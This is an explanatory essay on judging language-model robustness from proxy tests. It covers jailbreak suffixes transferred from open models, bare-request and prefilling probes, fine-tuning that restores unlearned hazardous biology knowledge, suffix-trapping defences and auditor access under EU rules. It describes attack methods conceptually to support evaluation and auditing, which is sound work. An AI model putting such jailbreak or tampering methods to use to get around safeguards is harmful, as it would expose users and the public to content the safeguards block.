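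## What a test on a proxy model shows about the target

People test a substitute when they cannot attack the target directly or cannot afford to. Outside researchers run gradient attacks on an open model when the company that sells the target keeps its parameters secret. Developers test a smaller or earlier version when the final one is still in training or costs too much to run thousands of times. A company that fine-tunes a public model may rely on published tests of the base model. An evaluator can also test the target itself with a substitute attack, such as one that takes a second per prompt instead of half an hour. These substitutions can be combined, so that a quick attack on a small open model replaces a slow attack on a large closed model.

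### What follows from a success or a failure

If a suffix computed on an open model makes the target answer a request that it otherwise refuses, the target has a weakness. This conclusion holds regardless of how similar the two models are, but it requires a reliable judge and a check that the target refuses the request without the suffix. The best white-box attack on the target under the same limits would succeed at least as often as the transferred attack.

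A failed transfer is much weaker evidence about the target than a successful one. In the tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes made on other models never worked on Llama 2, although suffixes made on Llama 2 itself often did.

Statistics can show how much a run of failures rules out. If each trial succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

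$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack fails in all 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 5.8%. The bound falls to 3.0% if it fails in all 100 trials, and to 1% if it fails in all 299.

The 5.8% bound applies only to the attack the evaluator ran, on prompts like those in the test, against the version tested. It also assumes independent trials. Fifty prompts made from ten requests, each worded five ways, may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, for which the bound is 26%. Both bounds are for the success rate of a single try. If the true rate were 5.8%, an attacker who made 50 more independent tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

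The same 50 failures give no bound on the success rate of a white-box attack, because none of the 50 trials was a white-box attack. Estimating that bound requires an assumption about the transfer ratio. The results of Yang and colleagues imply a ratio of 0.27 for Llama 2 under their relaxed loss. If an evaluator knew that this ratio applied to a new target, a transferred rate below 5.8% would mean a white-box rate below about 22%. With the ratio of 0.06 that the same method gave on Llama 3, the upper bound would be 97%, which is practically uninformative. An outsider cannot find out which ratio applies to a closed model.

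The target's white-box success rate can be higher or lower than the proxy's. The copy of Llama 2 that Meade and colleagues trained refused ordinary unsafe requests about as often as the original, but GCG broke it far more easily. Testing the copy would therefore have overestimated the original's vulnerability to GCG, and testing the original would have underestimated the copy's. An evaluator can try the attacks found on a proxy against the target, and the evidence about the target comes from those trials.

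### How close the proxy has to be

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks from surrogates that differed from the target to varying degrees. The attacks added faint noise to recordings to make speech recognition models transcribe them wrongly. The main score is the word error rate, which is the number of words replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% when a model inserts many extra words.

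Ordinary fine-tuning gave speech recognition models little protection against attacks computed on their public base models. These attacks raised the fine-tuned models' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, averaged over four base models and three languages. Models fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech were still vulnerable. Soft prompts also worked across fine-tuned versions of one language model.

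The results were very different when the fine-tuning included a defence against transferred attacks. Nafez and colleagues trained the target on recordings with noise computed from the base model's gradients, and on others with noise computed from a mixture of the base's and the target's gradients. They then attacked the defended models using several surrogates. One was the public base model. Another had the same defensive training on a different collection of recordings. The closest was trained on the target's own data and differed from the target only in its random seed. The table gives the word error rates.

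| Source of the attack | Polish, Whisper | Polish, wav2vec 2 | Portuguese, Whisper | Portuguese, wav2vec 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Public base model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Same procedure, other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Same procedure, same data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

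Attacks built on even the closest surrogate fell 7.6 to 9.3 points short of the white-box attack. Counting only the errors that the attacks added, they caused 75% to 80% as many as the white-box attack. Attacks built on the surrogate trained on other data caused 63% to 71% as many, and those built on the base model only 15% to 27%. Knowing the training procedure therefore helped the attacker much more than having the data. An outside evaluator of a commercial model usually doesn't know the procedure or have the data.

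Testing only with attacks from a proxy model can also favour the defence that is weaker against direct attacks. On the Polish Whisper model, training only against noise from the base model gave an error rate of 22.4% under attacks from the base model, compared with 44.0% for standard adversarial training. Under white-box attacks, the error rates were 65.8% for the first defence and 57.0% for standard adversarial training.

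In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report an even larger difference between a base model and its defended version for text. They fine-tuned three open chat models so that a suffix search drifts towards certain rare tokens and tends to get stuck there. Suffixes computed on the base models with a method designed for transfer worked on 38% to 89% of requests to those same models. The reported success rate on all three fine-tuned versions was zero, although the added weights take up only about 16 megabytes.

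The reported success rate of zero doesn't prove that none of the suffixes from the base models worked. Du and colleagues do not count a jailbreak as a success if its suffix contains one of the chosen tokens, because they argue that the defender could trace it. In their main tests of the defended models, this rule excluded 91 jailbreaks produced by the same attack method. The rule probably matters less for suffixes from the base models, which had no particular tendency to contain those tokens.

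The defence also works by misleading the search, which makes it resemble deliberate gradient masking. In one test, GCG used none of the chosen tokens, so the tracing rule could not have hidden any successes, yet the attack still failed on all 25 requests. By the formula above, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%. The test does not show how well attacks that search in a different way would perform.

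Both studies tested defences designed to block attacks, so they do not show how much an ordinary update changes a model. They still matter to anyone who tests an earlier version, because the later one may have had further training meant to stop known attacks. The mixed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro show that a later version is not necessarily safer.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that changes to a model, its surrounding software or how people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to list the conditions they depend on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. A result from a proxy would also need to list what training the target has had that the proxy has not.

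### Cheap tests as predictors of expensive ones

Even an evaluator who has the right model may lack the computing time to attack it thoroughly. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a quick test can predict the outcome of a slow one. The slow test combined six attacks, which together tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. A request counted as answered if any prompt worked. This took about 29 minutes per request on a high-end graphics processor, and the team ran it on 33 open models.

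Three quick tests served as comparisons. The first sends the bare request, and the second, called prefilling, writes the first words of a compliant reply for the model. Each takes about a second. The third takes about five seconds and optimizes input vectors, as in soft prompting, so it requires access to the model's parameters.

Across six model families, the bare request best indicated which models were more vulnerable. Its rank correlation with vulnerability was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models and equals 1 when two orders match exactly.

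The bare request was much less useful for estimating the success rate itself. Models generally answered fewer than 5% of bare requests, except for the most vulnerable ones, which the slow test broke almost every time. Several variants of Llama 3 8B scored close to zero, and the linear correlation with the slow test across all the variants was only 0.62. The other two quick tests gave better linear fits.

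With fewer than 50 prompts, even the ranking became erratic, because a robust model may score zero by chance. A model that answers 1% of bare requests has a 60% chance of answering none of 50. Beyer and colleagues expect evaluators to need more prompts as models become more robust.

Even if the correlation is high across many models, the quick test can be badly wrong about one of them. The copy of Llama 2 and the original, for example, would have looked almost equally safe on bare requests. The risk grows if developers train their models to do well on the quick test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a general problem of evaluation, in which optimization can improve a score while the property it is meant to measure remains uncertain.

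In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a substitute that errs in the opposite direction. They used tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights and are stronger than anything a user could send through a chat window. They tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge, in this case about hazardous biology. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five input attacks and six tampering attacks, and measured how far accuracy recovered on a multiple-choice test.

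Brief fine-tuning recovered the most unlearned knowledge. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of them, it also matched or beat a separate input attack that only the team members from UK AISI knew about. The unlearning method with the best overall score reduced the original model's accuracy from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised it only to 28%, which on its own would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

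Tampering results also helped predict the success of the strongest input attack. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks.

The predictions sometimes failed. On nine models that differed in their refusal training, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence that the success of tampering attacks reliably correlated with the success of input attacks, although fine-tuning still tended to be the stronger attack. On a different biology test, from UK AISI, most of the tampering results were only weakly informative. All the models came from Llama 3 8B, and most were successive checkpoints from a few training runs, so the 65 models amount to far fewer independent cases.

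Tampering also isn't guaranteed to do better than the best input attack. Fine-tuning can reveal that knowledge remains in a model without showing that any prompt would bring it out. If fine-tuning breaks nearly every model, its success rate doesn't help distinguish well-protected models from poorly protected ones. Still, the two kinds of test can be used together to estimate the target's vulnerability to inputs. An input attack that works on the target gives a lower bound, and tampering gives a rough upper bound. For the unlearned model just described, these were 28% and 66%.

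### The case for internal access

Outside evaluators seldom get the access that tampering requires. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for granting it. They point out that many attacks on closed models are transferred from an open one, and that an auditor with the target's parameters could run the same search directly on the target. An auditor who can only send queries can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are none.

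Internal access also lets testers attack activations, fine-tune the model to bring out suppressed abilities, and test the model and its filters separately. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits find more problems even in systems that users reach only through a chat window or similar interface.

For language models, the advantage of gradients is less certain. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks are competitive and that people write some of the most effective ones. Google DeepMind chose a search guided by output probabilities, and GCG performed poorly on DeepSeek-7B. These results also suggest that internal access helps only if the auditor does not rely on gradient searches alone.

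*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of query access, describing it as the minimum that an informative audit requires. It notes that query results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Query methods also work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. Faithfulness is the most important of these reasons to query the target, and a test on a proxy lacks it because its results come from a different system.

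Security is the main objection to internal access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several risks. Evaluators might work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, or use its gradients and activations to reconstruct some of its parameters. A leaked list of successful attacks would help people who want to misuse the model. Supervising outsiders also takes up company staff time.

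Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests without holding the parameters. The auditor would send a program to the developer's servers, which would run it on the model and return the results. In one variant, the auditor first develops the tests on a mock model. The developer would have to limit what the program returns, because someone could reconstruct the parameters from some results, such as the products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

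Auditors could instead work at the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site evaluation but consider it currently unfeasible. They focus on protecting remote evaluations with contracts and secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer where a program can process data without exposing it. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

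An auditor could measure a transfer gap with only limited remote access to the target. The auditor could supply the search program, the requests and suffixes computed on a surrogate. The developer's server could then run the search and test the suffixes on the target, and return both success rates with a sample of replies for checking the judge. The gradients and parameters would stay on the server. The auditor would still need assurance that the server had run the program on the right model.

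### European rules and current practice

European rules call for external evaluation but don't specify how deep the evaluators' access must be. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means in practice, and that it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

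They make the requirement more concrete by proposing three levels of access. Query access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in capabilities would call for partial access to the model's internals, such as output probabilities and some activations. They would reserve full white-box access for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

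ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that the Code also requires companies to protect their models against theft and unauthorized access. Developers have to satisfy both demands, which makes supervised or remote access more attractive than handing over the parameters.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company does not need independent evaluators if it can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies, which then serves as a proxy. One of the criteria is comparable benchmark performance. Such a comparison would be weak evidence about resistance to attacks unless the benchmarks included optimized attacks on both models.

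The European Commission can also request access to models itself, as part of enforcement powers that would apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

In practice, outside evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had about a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the top two not yet feasible.

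Because access varies, readers need to know what access the evaluators had. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban record each attack result with the target, the judge, the assumed access and the number of attempts. They draw narrower conclusions when a study leaves these out. Evaluators who use a proxy should also name it and explain how it relates to the target.

### Whether transferred attacks are the realistic test

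A developer might object that white-box results are irrelevant while the weights stay secret, because outsiders cannot carry out white-box attacks, while the transferred rate measures an attack they can carry out.

The speech-recognition results support this objection. Models given standard adversarial training, which aims at white-box robustness, had an average word error rate of 42.8% under attacks transferred from the base models and 20.3% on unaltered recordings. With the defence that Nafez and colleagues designed against transferred attacks, the rates were 27.8% and 18.9%. A company concerned only about attackers who have the base model would therefore have got worse protection and worse ordinary performance by preparing for a white-box attack.

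Besides copying attacks from a public model, outsiders can query the target and adapt their attacks, which more than doubled the success rate against layered safeguards in tests by McKenzie and colleagues. They can also build a better surrogate, such as by training it on the target's answers. In the speech study, a surrogate that had gone through the target's defensive training raised the error rate on the Polish Whisper model to 44.1%, compared with 24.2% for the base model. A realistic test of a secret model therefore has to include adaptive queries and the best surrogate an attacker could plausibly build.

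Someone could also steal the weights, or the developer could publish them. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model gives them some of the power that access to the weights would, even if it never releases them. The case for white-box tests is clearest when the developer publishes the weights, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. Developers have not always run such tests before a release. Che and colleagues point out that Meta mentioned no tampering attacks in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

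Transferred attacks improve even if the weights stay secret. Using the same surrogates, O-Attack more than doubled M-Attack's average success rate on commercial models, so an evaluator who relied on the older attack would have underestimated what outsiders could soon do without any new access. White-box and tampering tests give some indication of how much worse the results could get. Che and colleagues compare them to designing a building to bear several times its expected load.

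A developer needs a larger safety margin when its mistakes are harder to correct. A company that hosts its own model can retrain it, add a filter or withdraw it when a new attack appears. Transferred and query-based tests cover most of the immediate risk for such a model, as long as the company repeats them when the model or the available attacks change. If the company is about to publish the model's weights, the failure of transferred attacks is only weak evidence of safety, because anyone who downloads the weights can attack the model directly.
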